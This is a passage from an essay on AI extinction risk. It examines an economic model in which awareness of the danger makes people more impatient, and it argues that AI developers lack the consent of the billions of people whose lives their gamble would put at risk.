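### Whether awareness of the danger makes people more careful

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, describe a model in which people who learn of a serious risk of extinction become willing to pay less to prevent it. Each year, humanity faces a constant chance *M* of extinction, and while it survives, each person faces a constant chance *m* of dying. A selfish person doesn't care whether she dies alone or with everyone else, so she multiplies the value of a benefit next year by (1 − *M*)(1 − *m*), the chance that she will be alive to enjoy it.

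Someone who cares about her descendants as much as herself, and whose family stays the same size, discounts future benefits only for the risk of extinction. She multiplies a benefit's value by 1 − *M* for each year of delay, where *M* is the yearly chance of extinction. If she dies, her children can enjoy the benefit instead, but nobody can after extinction. If *M* rises from zero to 1 per cent, her family will value a benefit fifty years away at about 60 per cent of what they did before. Growiec and Prettner conclude that people who recognise a greater risk of extinction become more impatient, and so less willing to give something up now for safety later.

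With a constant population, humanity can expect to last about 1/*M* years in this model. Permanently reducing the annual risk from 2 to 1 per cent therefore raises the expected future from 50 years to 100. Reducing it from 3 to 2 per cent adds only about 17 years. The same reduction is worth less to people in greater danger, which makes it harder for them to start reducing the risk.

The model assumes that both risks stay constant and that people have no other reason to be impatient. It also assumes that people value only consumption, their own or their descendants', so it leaves out the possibility that their present work would be worth less without successors. Russett and Slemrod found that Americans who feared nuclear war were less likely to save, which fits the predicted impatience but does not show that they would have paid less to prevent a war.

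Growiec and Prettner also allow an exception. If people believed that a particular measure, such as pausing the development of dangerous AI capabilities, would lower the risk, they could support it and become more patient again. Much therefore depends on whether people think the risk can be reduced. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" seem to have thought so, but a developer who doesn't may find recklessness easier to justify. Suppose she believes that other companies have already made extinction 50 per cent likely, and that her own work would destroy humanity in 1 per cent of the remaining cases. By going ahead, she expects to lose only 0.3 of her 60 units, half of what she would expect to lose if the others were harmless.

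### The people who did not choose the gamble

A developer who honestly calculates that risking extinction serves her aims still may not be entitled to take that risk. A drunk driver risks never seeing his own family again, but the people he endangers at the bus stop have a stronger complaint against him, and they would have it even if he had excellent reasons to hurry home.

In the earlier example, one developer gains 2 units by adding one percentage point to the risk of extinction. If everyone would lose 80 units through extinction, she loses an expected 0.8 units herself and imposes the same expected loss on each of about eight billion other people. IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives".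 Everyone already alive would be a victim of extinction, so his complaint does not depend on whether we can wrong people who will never be born.

If AI cured most diseases, nearly everyone it saved would be someone other than its developers, and a critic who counts the harm to others must count these benefits too. But a surgeon needs the patient's consent as well as good odds, and superintelligence would expose eight billion people to the risk, including those who refuse. Bostrom recognises that people's interests conflict. The old and the sick have more reason to want an early launch because they may not survive a long delay, while the young and healthy can wait.

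Häggström is 58, so by this reasoning he should be in more of a hurry than most. Yet in *Full speed ahead* he calls the case for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances, and says that Amodei has more influence than almost anyone over whether he will live to 65. Even if Häggström is mistaken about what is good for him, that would not entitle Amodei to take that risk on his behalf. Amodei himself writes that "society must have a say in how this technology is used", and the people at risk could reasonably ask for a say in whether companies build it at all.

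The charge of self-defeat can still be useful against a developer who is unmoved by what he might do to others. He may slow down when he sees that he could lose the audience for his life's work, much as a drunk driver may slow down to avoid damaging his car. But if the odds shifted in his favour, he would have no reason left to go slowly, even though the people he endangers would be as unwilling as before to bear the risk.
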